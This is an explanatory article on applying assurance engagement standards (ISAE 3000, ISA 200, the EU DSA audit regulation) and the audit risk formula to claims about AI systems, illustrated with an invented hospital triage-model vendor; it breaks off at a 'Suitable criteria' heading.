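# Assurance engagement standards and audit risk applied to AI systems

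## What an assurance engagement is

An assurance engagement is work in which an independent auditor gathers evidence and gives intended users a conclusion on how something measures up to stated criteria. The yearly audit of a company's accounts is the most familiar kind, but auditors also give conclusions on a factory's greenhouse gas emissions, a bank's compliance with a law or the workings of a computer system. In each case somebody has made a claim that other people want to act on but cannot easily check for themselves.

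Assurance developed around financial reporting. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern history of auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised), or ISAE 3000, sets the general rules for claims outside historical financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published the standard and the conceptual framework behind it in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015), a national edition with updates to July 2022, has the same core definitions.

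ISAE 3000 is deliberately general. Among the things an auditor might examine, the framework lists the fitness for purpose of a software package, and an AI system fits under that heading without strain. An invented case will show how. A vendor sells hospitals a triage model, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, and states that the model missed no more than 2% of urgent cases last year. (The figure is illustrative, like every figure attached to this vendor.)

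### The five elements

The framework has five elements: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate underlying subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

The three parties are the auditor (called the "practitioner" in ISAE 3000), the party responsible for the thing under examination, and the intended users of the auditor's report. Here the vendor is the responsible party, or auditee, and the hospitals that buy the model are the intended users. The auditee may be one of the intended users but never the only one, because the report is meant to give someone else grounds for confidence. In addition, a measurer applies the criteria and produces the figure, and an engaging party agrees the terms with the auditor. These two roles may fall to the same organisations or to others, but the auditor cannot be the auditee, the engaging party or an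 intended user.

AI systems can make these roles hard to assign. If each hospital sets its own alarm threshold, the hospitals cause some of the missed cases, and the auditor needs to know who is responsible for what. The best evidence is a written acknowledgement of responsibility. Whoever measures the figure also needs a reasonable basis for it, and under ISAE 3000 the fact that an auditor will report on it later does not replace that basis.

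The underlying subject matter is how the triage model behaved on last year's patients. The subject matter information is the claim that results from measuring that behavior, here that the model missed "no more than 2%" of urgent cases. A misstatement is a difference between what the auditee states and what the criteria require it to state, whether through error or intent. If a model misses 10% of urgent cases and the vendor reports 10%, there is no misstatement, and the auditor can give that claim a clean conclusion. An audited model may therefore still be unsafe, but the hospitals have an accurate figure and a reason not to buy it.

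Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. For a miss rate, they would have to specify what an urgent case is, who decides whether a patient was one, and what counts as a miss. One vendor might define urgency by a senior nurse's verdict and another by admission to intensive care within a day, and the same model would then have two different miss rates on the same patients. The IAASB gives the similar example of customer satisfaction, which a company could measure by complaints resolved or by repeat purchases. Users must be able to consult the criteria, because otherwise they cannot know what the 2% miss rate means.

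Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor quality, since another ten thousand rows from a badly labelled log do not correct the labels. Evidence is usually, though not always, more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is documented rather than recalled. Patient records that the auditor collects from the hospitals would therefore normally be more reliable than the vendor's spreadsheet of the same cases. Even good evidence is ordinarily persuasive rather than conclusive. A conclusion about a process ordinarily does not extend past the period examined, so a vendor that retrains its model in January cannot rely on a report about the previous year.

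The engagement ends with a written report, in which the auditor identifies the claim and the criteria, separates the auditee's responsibilities from the auditor's own, describes any significant limits on the measurement, summarises the work and gives a conclusion. The auditor modifies that conclusion if evidence is missing or the claim is materially wrong. A badge cannot replace the report, so an auditor who lets a client display one must make the report readily available alongside it, for instance through a link.

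### Who does the measuring

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the underlying subject matter, and the auditor checks the result. For example, the vendor counts its misses and reports a miss rate of 2% or less, and the auditor tests whether that figure is right. In a direct engagement, the auditor counts the misses and presents the miss rate in or alongside the report.

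A direct engagement is stronger in one respect, because the auditor, not the auditee, produces the measurement. However, the auditor is then no longer independent of the claim and takes on the added risk of measuring wrongly. According to the IAASB, the value of such work comes from the auditor's independence from the parties and from the thing measured, together with the care taken over the evidence. An auditor who measured emissions directly would calibrate the monitoring devices or test someone else's calibration, whereas someone only compiling figures would accept the readings as given. For a triage model, the equivalent would be to check how patients came to be labelled "urgent". The auditor may still need the auditee's records. The framework allows the auditor to use data from an information system that the responsible party maintains, and a vendor's logs may be the only record of what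 the model did at a particular time.

The detailed requirements in ISAE 3000 are for attestation engagements, but auditors may adapt them to direct engagements as circumstances require. That leaves a fair amount to judgement in AI work, where outsiders often measure a system without any prior claim from its developer. Mökander gives the example of a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that systems for classifying people's gender from images were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Their measurement resembles that in a direct engagement, but to carry one out they would also have needed an identified responsible party, intended users, a firm with a system of quality control, and a formal conclusion at a stated level of assurance.

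*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes another combination of roles, in which the AI developer is the responsible party, a specialist technical firm is the measurer, and a regulator or business customer both commissions the work and uses the report. Brown writes for BABL AI, an AI-audit firm, and so has an interest in the market he describes, but his reading of the roles follows the standard closely. Having the auditee sign for the auditor's figures afterwards does not turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement.

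### The family of standards

ISAE 3000 covers assurance engagements that more specific standards do not. The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) govern audits of financial statements. According to the IAASB's *Staff Overview*, ISAE 3402 deals with reports on controls at a service organisation (a company that does work for others) where those controls are likely to matter to its customers' financial reporting. It applies in addition to ISAE 3000. A firm that runs an AI service for processing other companies' invoices could well fall under ISAE 3402.

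Assurance of sustainability reports now has its own standard, ISSA 5000, which the IAASB issued in November 2024. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), a set of staff answers, confirms that the standard takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, or for information as at a specific date on or after that day. From then on, ISAE 3000 no longer applies internationally to sustainability work. Auditors in a country that has not yet adopted ISSA 5000 may keep using a locally adopted ISAE 3000, but they cannot claim compliance with the IAASB's standards for that work. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Jurisdictional Adoption Details* tracks adoption by country. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 stays in use for the remaining subjects.

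| Standard | Scope | A claim that would fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| ISAs | Audits of historical financial information | An AI company's annual accounts |
| ISAE 3402, with ISAE 3000 | Controls at a service organisation that bear on customers' financial reporting | "Our controls over automated invoice processing worked all year" |
| ISSA 5000 | Sustainability information | The greenhouse gas emissions of a company's data centres |
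| ISAE 3000 (Revised) | Other assurance engagements | "Our triage model missed no more than 2% of urgent cases" |

The data scientist Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, calls ISAE 3000 the natural home of AI assurance and points to sustainability assurance, often done under the same standard, as a close parallel. Sustainability assurance now has its own standard, but assurance of claims about AI behaviour still depends on ISAE 3000, the general standard.

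### Evaluation, internal audit and certification

A model evaluation measures a system by running it on a set of inputs and scoring the outputs. In ISAE 3000's terms, the evaluator acts as the measurer. Brown treats assurance as a separate layer, in which an independent professional judges the evidence from testing and issues an opinion that others can reasonably rely on. A benchmark score for the triage model would be evidence about the 2% claim, possibly strong evidence. But someone would still have to check whether the test cases resembled a hospital's own patients, and whether the vendor had run the test six times and published the best result.

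Commissioned testing can also be an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures and the practitioner reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. An example would be running a fixed list of attacks against a chatbot and reporting which ones succeeded. In an assurance engagement, by contrast, the auditor decides what work is needed to support a conclusion and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up.

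Internal audit is a function inside the auditee that examines and tries to improve the organisation's governance, risk management and controls. Its staff may know the AI system far better than any outsider, but they work for the organisation that makes the claim. The external auditor must ask whether such a function exists and what it has found. The external auditor may use its work after evaluating the internal auditors' objectivity, competence and methods, and whether the work itself is adequate. Legara advises company boards to use internal audit to check that AI controls operate as designed, and to consider an outside audit as well for systems with serious consequences for customers, employees or the public.

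ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, which includes its policies, risk processes, responsibilities and documentation. An outside body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if the system conforms. IEC (2025) classes this as third-party conformity assessment, and ISO (2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, that sets additional requirements for the certifying bodies. The certifier is therefore independent and works to published rules, which makes the certificate easier to mistake for assurance about a model. But the certificate concerns how the organisation manages AI. Brown observes that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. Similarly, the triage vendor could hold a valid certificate while its product has a miss rate of 9%.

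An auditor can give an ISAE 3000 conclusion on a process as well as on behaviour, for example on a statement that the vendor's controls over retraining worked throughout the year. Covering processes therefore does not distinguish certification from assurance. Readers should check which claim, criteria and level of assurance the report states.

Mökander reports widespread concern about confusion over the word "audit", which researchers and practitioners use in different ways. Legara uses "assurance" for the formal conclusion of an AI audit, including an audit of a management framework. Under the framework, a practitioner reporting on work that is not an assurance engagement should avoid inappropriate use of the words "assurance", "audit" and "review". This applies only to people who work under the IAASB's standards, and many people who test AI systems do not.

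The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* is about auditors' own use of AI tools, not audits of AI systems. The board began publishing the series on 11 November 2026. An introduction and the first guide are out, and the rest are planned for 2027. The guides are relevant to a firm that uses a language model to read contracts, but they add no requirements and offer no method for auditing the model's developer.

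### Accepting the engagement

Before accepting the triage vendor as a client, the auditor must establish that the engagement meets ISAE 3000's preconditions, which largely follow the five elements. The parties' roles must be suitable. The underlying subject matter must be identifiable and possible to measure consistently. The criteria must be suitable (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable) and available to the users. The auditor must expect to obtain the evidence needed to support the conclusion. The conclusion must go into a written report, and the engagement must have a rational purpose.

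Independence and competence are separate conditions. The partner in charge needs skill in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. An outside machine-learning expert can do part of the work, but the auditor remains responsible. Brown thinks the combination of assurance skill and AI expertise is scarce, because the firms best able to test AI systems often lack deep assurance training, and firms with that training often lack the expertise to test AI systems.

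Unsuitable criteria can prevent an engagement from starting. A vendor that asks for a conclusion that its model is "fair" gives the auditor nothing to measure the model against, and the IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Choosing better criteria or narrowing the claim may solve the problem. An auditor who cannot report on whether the triage model is safe may be able to report on its miss rate for adult patients in a given year, if the report makes clear that it covers only that. But a narrower claim can also mislead, so when an engagement covers only part of a subject, the auditor should consider whether that part meets users' needs and whether less favorable parts, such as the miss rate for children, are going unreported.

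Before accepting an engagement, the auditor has to predict whether it will be able to get the evidence it needs. It can ask the auditee to acknowledge a duty to hand over all the relevant information it is aware of, supply more on request, and give unrestricted access to its staff. Evidence may still be unavailable even if the auditee is willing to provide it. For example, if the vendor's retention policy deletes model outputs after 90 days, nobody can use them in December to recount a year of misses. The engaging party can also restrict the work through the terms it proposes. If the auditor expects those restrictions to make it decline to give any conclusion, it must turn the work down as an assurance engagement unless law or regulation requires it.

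The same exception applies when any other precondition is missing and the client cannot fix it. If the law forces the auditor to proceed, the report must not mention ISAE 3000, because the work does not comply with it.

The test of rational purpose is looser. The auditor considers who chose the criteria, whether parts of the claim fall outside the engagement and why, and whether the client intends to attach the auditor's name to the product inappropriately. An engagement is more likely to pass if the intended users helped choose the criteria, which in the example would mean asking the hospitals what they count as an urgent case.

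The auditor checks the preconditions using preliminary knowledge and discussion with the parties, so an auditee that is hiding something can pass. An auditor who later finds a precondition missing must discuss it with the auditee and decide whether to continue, and must consider withdrawing if the criteria or subject matter prove unsuitable.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The terms of the engagement also set how much assurance the auditor will seek. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and limited assurance is lower. In both cases the auditor works to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the claim contains a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to change users' decisions. The auditor accepts more audit risk when giving limited assurance.

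Reasonable and limited assurance reports word their conclusions differently. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the vendor's statement on missed urgent cases is, in all material respects, fairly stated." For limited assurance, the auditor reports that, based on the procedures and the evidence, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is materially wrong. How much a reader can rely on that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. The auditor must therefore summarise the work in a limited assurance report, usually in more detail than for reasonable assurance, and state that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

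ISAE 3000 sets out the requirements on risk in two parallel columns, and the differences are easy to miss on a quick reading.

| Task | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the subject | Enough to identify areas where a material misstatement is likely | Enough to identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
| Examine how the auditee arrived at the claim | Consider the process | Understand the relevant internal controls, evaluate their design, and establish by more than asking the responsible staff that they exist in practice |
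| Gather evidence | Address the likely areas | Respond to the assessed risks, and test whether controls work when relying on them or when other procedures alone cannot give enough evidence |
| React to signs of trouble | Do further work until able to conclude that the matter is unlikely to cause a material misstatement, or that it does cause one | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned work when new evidence conflicts with the old |

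On the triage claim, an auditor seeking limited assurance might interview the vendor's data team, compare miss rates by quarter, notice a sudden fall in the summer and ask about it. If the team explains that the vendor released an improved version in June, and that fits what the auditor already knows, the explanation may be enough evidence. An auditor seeking reasonable assurance would need an expectation precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, and would probably draw patient records, recalculate the rate and test how cases get their labels. Interviews and trend comparisons can provide much of the evidence for a limited engagement, but they are also the easiest procedures for a dishonest auditee to satisfy, with a plausible story and consistent figures.

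Limited assurance has the same standard of correctness as reasonable assurance. The same criteria are suitable at both levels, and materiality stays the same because it depends on what users need to know, not on how much work the auditor does. If a miss rate of 3% instead of 2% would change a hospital's decision, the difference is material at either level. An auditor who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

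Limited assurance also covers a wide range. The lowest level need only be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and the highest is just below reasonable assurance. Auditors use professional judgement to decide where an engagement falls within that range, and the IAASB does not think they can ordinarily quantify the level. It acknowledges that a wrong conclusion may sometimes have such serious consequences for users that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. This seems to apply to a hospital deciding whether to let software triage its emergency patients.

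## The audit risk formula

Auditors can work out how much testing a conclusion requires by splitting audit risk into three parts and multiplying them:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would contain a material misstatement if nobody at the auditee checked it. Control risk is the chance that the auditee's own checks fail to prevent, or to detect and correct, the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. A materially wrong claim gets a clean opinion only if an error arises and gets past both the auditee and the auditor, and the product of the three risks is the chance that this happens.

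The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot directly influence them. It therefore decides how much audit risk to accept, estimates these two risks and solves for detection risk.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the auditor in the triage example wants an audit risk of 5%. It assesses inherent risk at 0.8, because nurses disagree about which patients were urgent and the vendor gains from a low figure. It assesses control risk at 0.5, because a second team at the vendor rechecks some of the labels. The risk of material misstatement is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so detection risk may be at most 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. The auditor therefore needs procedures that would catch a material misstatement at least seven times out of eight.

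If the auditor learns that the second team never did its rechecks, it can no longer rely on the controls. Control risk becomes 1, the risk of material misstatement rises to 0.8, and the permitted detection risk falls to 0.0625. The procedures must now catch a material misstatement fifteen times out of sixteen, so the auditor needs more or better evidence to give the same opinion.

### Origins in American standards

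Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, traces the formula to two American statements, SAP 54 of 1972 and the later SAS 39. The formula in an appendix to SAS 39 multiplied three risks: that internal controls miss an error, that the auditor's analytical review (a comparison of the figures with what the auditor would expect) misses it, and that detailed testing misses it. The drafters left out inherent risk, implicitly setting it at 1, because they considered it difficult and potentially costly to quantify and considered the omission conservative.

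The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced inherent risk in SAS 47, *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983). The AICPA's draft, *Materiality and audit risk in conducting an audit* (1982), had described audit risk as the risk that an auditor "may unknowingly fail to appropriately qualify his opinion" on materially misstated accounts. According to the US audit regulator's copy of the standard, the PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, SAS 47 took effect for periods beginning after 30 June 1984 and remained in force until new standards replaced it for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010.

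Leslie, who served on the AICPA's task force on the subject, reports that some members feared the new factor would reduce audit work, because an auditor under price pressure could always claim that inherent risk was low. He also notes that the 5% in the appendix to SAS 39 was apparently only an illustration but seems to have become a standard.

The AICPA was cautious about the arithmetic. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, refers to the "implicit formula" of SAS 47. Dhar, Lewis and Peters (1987) write that the AICPA presented the model as purely conceptual and said little about whether or how anyone could measure its parts.

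### What the international standards require

The international standards are even less prescriptive. *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets the overall objectives of a financial audit. It describes audit risk as "a function of" the risks of material misstatement and detection risk, but does not require auditors to multiply them. It treats risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement, and lets auditors express the risk of material misstatement in percentages or in words. It mentions a mathematical model only as something some auditors find useful when planning. An auditor could rate the triage vendor's inherent risk "high" and its control risk "moderate", then plan demanding tests without multiplying anything. Singapore's standard on risk assessment, ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised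 August 2021)* (2021), uses the same "function" wording.

The older text of ISA 200 let auditors assess inherent risk and control risk together or separately. *Conforming and Consequential Amendments to Other Standards arising from Proposed SA 315(Revised)* (2023), India's version of later amendments, notes that the revised standard on risk assessment requires a separate assessment of inherent risk, which auditors can still express in percentages or words. Separate assessment is useful when controls turn out not to work, because an auditor who had recorded only the combined 0.4 for the triage vendor would not know how far to raise it.

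ISAE 3000, which would govern the triage engagement, is looser still. The IAASB writes that the three components "can" represent the risk, and that some may be absent or insignificant in a given engagement. It considers control risk more useful for a claim about performance, such as a miss rate, than for a claim about whether a control works. If the vendor states that its retraining controls worked all year, the auditor is examining those controls, and there may be no second set of controls over the statement. Control risk may also matter less in limited assurance, where auditors often gather evidence without testing controls.

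### Dependence between the risks

Multiplying the three risks suggests that they are independent. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports the common objection that they are not, and that ignoring this can bias the estimate of audit risk. Cushing and Loebbecke raised the problem in 1983, soon after the AICPA drafted its standard. In a passage that Leslie quotes, they suggested defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the auditee's internal controls.

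The component risks can be multiplied even if they are not independent, as long as each is estimated given the earlier steps. Control risk then has to be the chance that the controls miss the kinds of error that actually arise, and detection risk the chance that the auditor misses the errors that got past the controls. An auditor who estimates each risk separately and then multiplies them can be badly wrong. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) likewise warns that the model works only if auditors consider the components in relation to each other.

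An example of 1,000 imaginary audits like the one of the triage vendor, again with illustrative numbers, shows how. In 800 of them an error arises, obvious in 400 cases and subtle in the other 400. The vendors' controls catch every obvious error and no subtle one, so control risk is 0.5. The auditor tried its tests on a mixture of both kinds and found that they miss one error in eight, which would be 100 of the 800, all of them subtle. It therefore records a detection risk of 0.125 and an audit risk of 5%. But only the subtle errors reach the auditor, and its tests miss 100 of those 400, so the true detection risk is 0.25 and the true audit risk is 10%.

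The vendor's checkers and the auditor could easily miss the same misstatement if both worked from the same log of patient labels, since a wrong label would mislead them both. If an auditee knew the tests, it could also choose a misstatement that they would be unlikely to catch.

Leslie accepted that the components could overlap but thought that Cushing and Loebbecke had overstated the overlap. He read their article as implying that inherent risk must be high wherever control risk is high. He gave the counterexample of a company that makes concrete road supports weighing at least two tons each. The company has weak controls against theft because guards and alarms would be a waste of money, but its inherent risk of theft is also low because the supports are so heavy. Leslie proposed assessing preventive controls together with inherent risk and keeping only the controls that detect errors as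 a separate factor.

Kinney doubted that auditors could separate inherent risk from control risk, because a control can deter errors as well as detect them. An airport X-ray machine, for example, detects guns but also discourages passengers from bringing them. He preferred a single judgement of the chance that a material error arises and survives all the auditee's controls. Later standards require a separate assessment of inherent risk, but his objection seems sound for many AI systems. A vendor's automatic check on labels may both correct errors and make its staff label more carefully.

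### Where the numbers come from

Kinney's airport example also shows why inherent risk is hard to estimate. A security worker asked how many passengers would carry guns if there were no controls would probably answer that nobody has ever observed that. The triage auditor likewise has no observations to support its inherent risk estimate of 0.8, unless the vendor once published miss rates without checking them.

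Dhar and colleagues spent two years studying how two of the then "big eight" accounting firms planned their audits. The auditors estimated what an account should show, given changes since the previous year, and investigated balances that did not fit. They considered whether managers had a motive to misstate the figure, how much judgement it allowed, and how complicated the calculation was. The researchers concluded that a useful assessment of inherent risk explains why an account is risky. For the triage vendor, an auditor could use the explanation "staff changed the definition of an urgent case in June" to decide which records to examine, but could not do so from an inherent risk value of 0.8 alone.

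A wrong estimate also makes the result wrong. If the vendor's control risk is actually 0.75 and the auditor puts it at 0.5, the planned detection risk of 0.125 gives an audit risk of 7.5%, and the auditor can't detect the mistake from the calculation. Kinney also worried about double counting. He thought many auditors already made some allowance for inherent risk when they judged internal controls, so multiplying by a separate inherent risk below 1 would lead them to do too little testing.

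In 1992, Srivastava and Shafer proposed formulas for audit risk that use belief functions instead of ordinary probabilities. With belief functions, the support for a statement and the support for its opposite need not add up to 1. An auditor with no evidence about the vendor's controls can therefore record that lack of evidence instead of entering a 50% chance that the controls fail. This represents ignorance more accurately, but the auditor still has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim.

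### The chance that the claim is wrong after a clean audit

An audit risk of 5% means that, before the audit starts, there is a 5% chance that the claim is materially wrong *and* the auditor misses it. A hospital might mistake this for the chance that a claim with a clean opinion is materially wrong, which is what the hospital wants to know.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a claim the auditor passes is materially wrong. Of 1,000 illustrative claims like the vendor's, 400 are materially wrong after the vendor's own controls. With a detection risk of 0.125, the auditor catches 350 of them and passes 50. If it never raises a false alarm, it also passes all 600 correct claims. Of its 650 clean opinions, 50 are then wrong, so the chance is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6), or about 7.7%.

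The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with audit risk held at 5%. The last column shows the detection risk that would bring the hospital's figure down to 5%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Risk of material misstatement | Detection risk the formula allows | Chance that a passed claim is wrong | Detection risk needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 0.47 |
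| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 7.7% | 0.079 |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 11% | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 0.0625 | 20% | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 50% | 0.003 |

The difference hardly matters for claims that were probably right already. For a vendor without reliable controls, however, a 5% audit risk leaves the hospital with a one in five chance that the claim is materially wrong. In Leslie's extreme case, the auditor already knows that a material error exists. The formula still yields a small audit risk, but any clean opinion is certain to be wrong.

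Leslie and two co-authors had published their own correction in 1979, and a Canadian research study adopted it the following year. It gives a different answer for the triage vendor. Leslie divides the product by the sum of itself and the chance that no error arose, which gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%. He leaves out the 400 cases in which an error arose and the vendor corrected it, because the auditor can find out what the vendor's checkers found. If they found nothing, either there was no error or everyone missed it, and 20% is right. An auditor who does not know what the checkers found should count the 400 corrected claims among the correct ones, which brings the figure back to 7.7%. Kinney calls this the "more complete formulation".

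Kinney also drops the assumption that there are no false alarms. If the auditor wrongly withheld a clean opinion from 10% of the 600 correct claims, 540 would pass, and the chance that a passed claim is wrong would rise to about 8.5%.

All these versions also simplify by assuming that an account contains either no error or an error just large enough to be material. Leslie tried other assumptions on a sample in which the auditor finds no errors. If the account was equally likely beforehand to contain no error or a material one, the chance of a material error afterwards was about 3%. If the error was equally likely to be just below or just above the materiality threshold, the chance stayed close to 50%, because it is very hard to distinguish those two cases from a sample. A triage model with a true miss rate very near the material level would cause the same difficulty. Kinney was not convinced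 that allowing for a full range of errors would change sample sizes much, and thought the imprecision of the auditor's own estimates might matter more.

### The formula as a planning aid

*Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes the two main approaches that existed by the early 1990s: the multiplicative "planned risk" model of the United States and Britain, and the Bayesian "posterior risk" model of Canada. Defenders of the planned risk model usually argue that it is a planning tool, meant to help an auditor decide how much to test rather than to measure what anyone should believe afterwards.

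Kinney agreed that the formula needed improvement but defended its use because it identifies the factors that matter and the direction in which each should change the work. He knew of no evidence that auditors who did without it tested more thoroughly. He also thought that an auditor who strongly expected a material error would probably estimate its size so that the client could correct it, rather than use the formula to test whether the claim could pass. If so, the triage vendor's auditor would recount the misses and ask the vendor to publish the new rate, and the bottom rows of the table would seldom apply.

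Leslie had already answered the argument about planning. He wrote that the model an auditor plans with should be consistent with the one used to evaluate the evidence, because otherwise an auditor who finds no error simply assumes that the target has been met. He calculated that in one case with high inherent risk, aiming for the right posterior risk would require more than twice the sample size that the AICPA's product formula called for.

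The defence works if auditors use the formula only to compare plans, such as to see that losing the vendor's controls halves the permitted detection risk. It does not justify telling a hospital that the vendor's claim has a 5% chance of being wrong.

### The same terms in EU platform audits

Law on algorithmic systems has since adopted the vocabulary of audit risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have their compliance independently audited at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for those audits and requires reasonable assurance. Its recitals discuss recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and applications based on large language models, such as chat functions.

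Article 2 defines the same four risks as ISA 200, but differently.

| Risk | ISA 200 | Regulation 2024/436, Article 2(8) to (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit risk | An inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement | An incorrect opinion or conclusion about compliance |
| Inherent risk | A material misstatement, before considering controls | Non-compliance stemming from the service, its context or the obligation |
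| Control risk | The auditee's controls do not prevent, or detect and correct, a material misstatement | The provider's controls do not prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time |
| Detection risk | The auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that could be material | The auditor misses a misstatement relevant to assessing compliance |

Audit risk under the regulation includes both the risk of missing a platform's violation and the risk of wrongly finding that it broke the law. IFAC excludes the equivalent of the second mistake from audit risk in a financial audit and calls that risk ordinarily insignificant. Woodhead (1997), in *The other audit risk*, objected to this omission because an unrepresentative sample can lead an auditor to reject a correct balance. A false finding of non-compliance could matter a good deal to a platform, since regulators may use the audit in enforcement.

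The other, less obvious change is that inherent risk is now about non-compliance, while control risk and detection risk are still about misstatements, which in the regulation means errors and omissions in what the provider gives the auditor. Either can happen without the other. A platform may break a rule and give the auditor complete and accurate records that show it, or follow the rule but supply a faulty log.

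The three risks therefore no longer describe one error passing through successive checks, and their product is not the probability of any particular event. Under the duty to disclose the main parameters of a recommender system, for example, a provider's disclosure may fall short even though its records are accurate. There is then no misstatement to miss, so a calculation with a detection risk of zero would give an audit risk of zero, even though the auditor could still misjudge whether the disclosure was adequate. If a provider is certain to comply, inherent risk is zero and so is the product, but the auditor could still reach a wrong negative conclusion because of a faulty log.

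A correct calculation would add the probabilities of each kind of wrong conclusion. Suppose a platform has a 20% chance of being non-compliant. The auditor would miss non-compliance 15% of the time, through bad information or its own misjudgement, and would wrongly fail a compliant platform 2% of the time. Audit risk is then 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 4.6%. An auditor could restore part of the original chain by having the provider formally declare compliance, since any breach would make that declaration a misstatement. But Article 5 does not include such a declaration in the minimum information a provider must supply before the audit procedures begin, and the chain would still leave out wrong findings of non-compliance.

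Under Article 9 of the Commission's rules, the auditor must "consider" inherent, control and detection risks separately for each obligation or commitment it audits, but does not have to multiply them. It must include a substantiated analysis of these risks in its report. The auditor does this analysis before carrying out any audit procedures, and updates it if new evidence materially changes its assessment. It must take into account the nature of the service and of the obligation, and the social and economic context, including how likely and how severe a crisis might be. It also uses any earlier audits of the service, official guidance and published audit reports on similar providers.

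Assessing risk separately for each obligation makes sense because the risks can differ widely within one company. A platform popular with children may have a high inherent risk under the duty to protect minors and a low one under the duty to publish a report on time. The risk analysis is also supposed to determine which tests the auditor uses. For a recommender system that personalises its results and changes frequently, the Commission wants tests designed to minimise detection risk. For a chat function built on a language model, it wants the auditor to assess the provider's controls first, and to combine several methods if those controls are weak or inconclusive. A provider that has analysed its own inherent and control risks must give the auditor that analysis, but the auditor draws up its methods without the provider's influence.

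The auditor then combines its conclusions on the legal obligations into a single opinion, which is negative if any of them is negative. If an auditor held audit risk to 5% on each of 20 obligations, and its mistakes were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one conclusion was wrong. The regulation sets no numerical limit on audit risk for a single obligation or for the overall opinion.

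## What counts as a material misstatement about an AI system

An auditor has to know what counts as a material misstatement before estimating any of these risks. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is an error in a claim about a system, not a flaw in the system itself, so a vendor that truthfully reports a dangerous miss rate has not misstated anything.

A vendor can also make a false claim about a safe model. Suppose another vendor's model misses only 1% of urgent cases, but the vendor tells hospitals that a nurse reviews every patient the model ranks as non-urgent, when no nurse does. That claim could be material, because a hospital that believes it may decide not to add its own check. The IAASB counts false wording and omissions, as well as wrong numbers, as misstatements, so a vendor can misstate its model's record by leaving something out.

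### Claims and rules

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the system, or the company that runs it, meets a rule. For example, a health regulator might ban triage models that miss more than 5% of urgent cases. This rule and the figures below are illustrative.

| True miss rate | Stated miss rate | Is the statement wrong? | Does the model meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
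| 3% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | No | No |
| 10% | 2% | Yes | No |

The vendor that accurately reported its 10% miss rate would get a clean conclusion on that figure but fail the compliance audit. The vendor that reported 2% when its rate was 3% would pass the compliance audit, although hospitals might care a lot about the difference.

In a compliance engagement, the company usually makes a claim such as "we complied with the rule last year", and a breach makes that claim false. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can report on the company's claim or directly on whether the company complied.

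The wording of the auditor's conclusion matters most when the auditee admits a problem. Suppose a vendor's table understates its misses, but the vendor discloses and properly explains the error in a covering statement. The IAASB normally requires a qualified or adverse conclusion about the miss rate itself. But if the engagement terms specifically require a conclusion on the vendor's statement, the auditor gives an unqualified conclusion, because the statement is true, and adds a paragraph pointing to the admission. Hospitals could therefore receive either an unqualified or an adverse conclusion on the same facts.

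Partial compliance is also a matter of judgement under ISAE 3000. If a company met nine provisions of a law and broke one, the auditor considers how significant that provision is and how it relates to the others. The EU's platform audits don't allow this judgement, since one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### Suitable criteria

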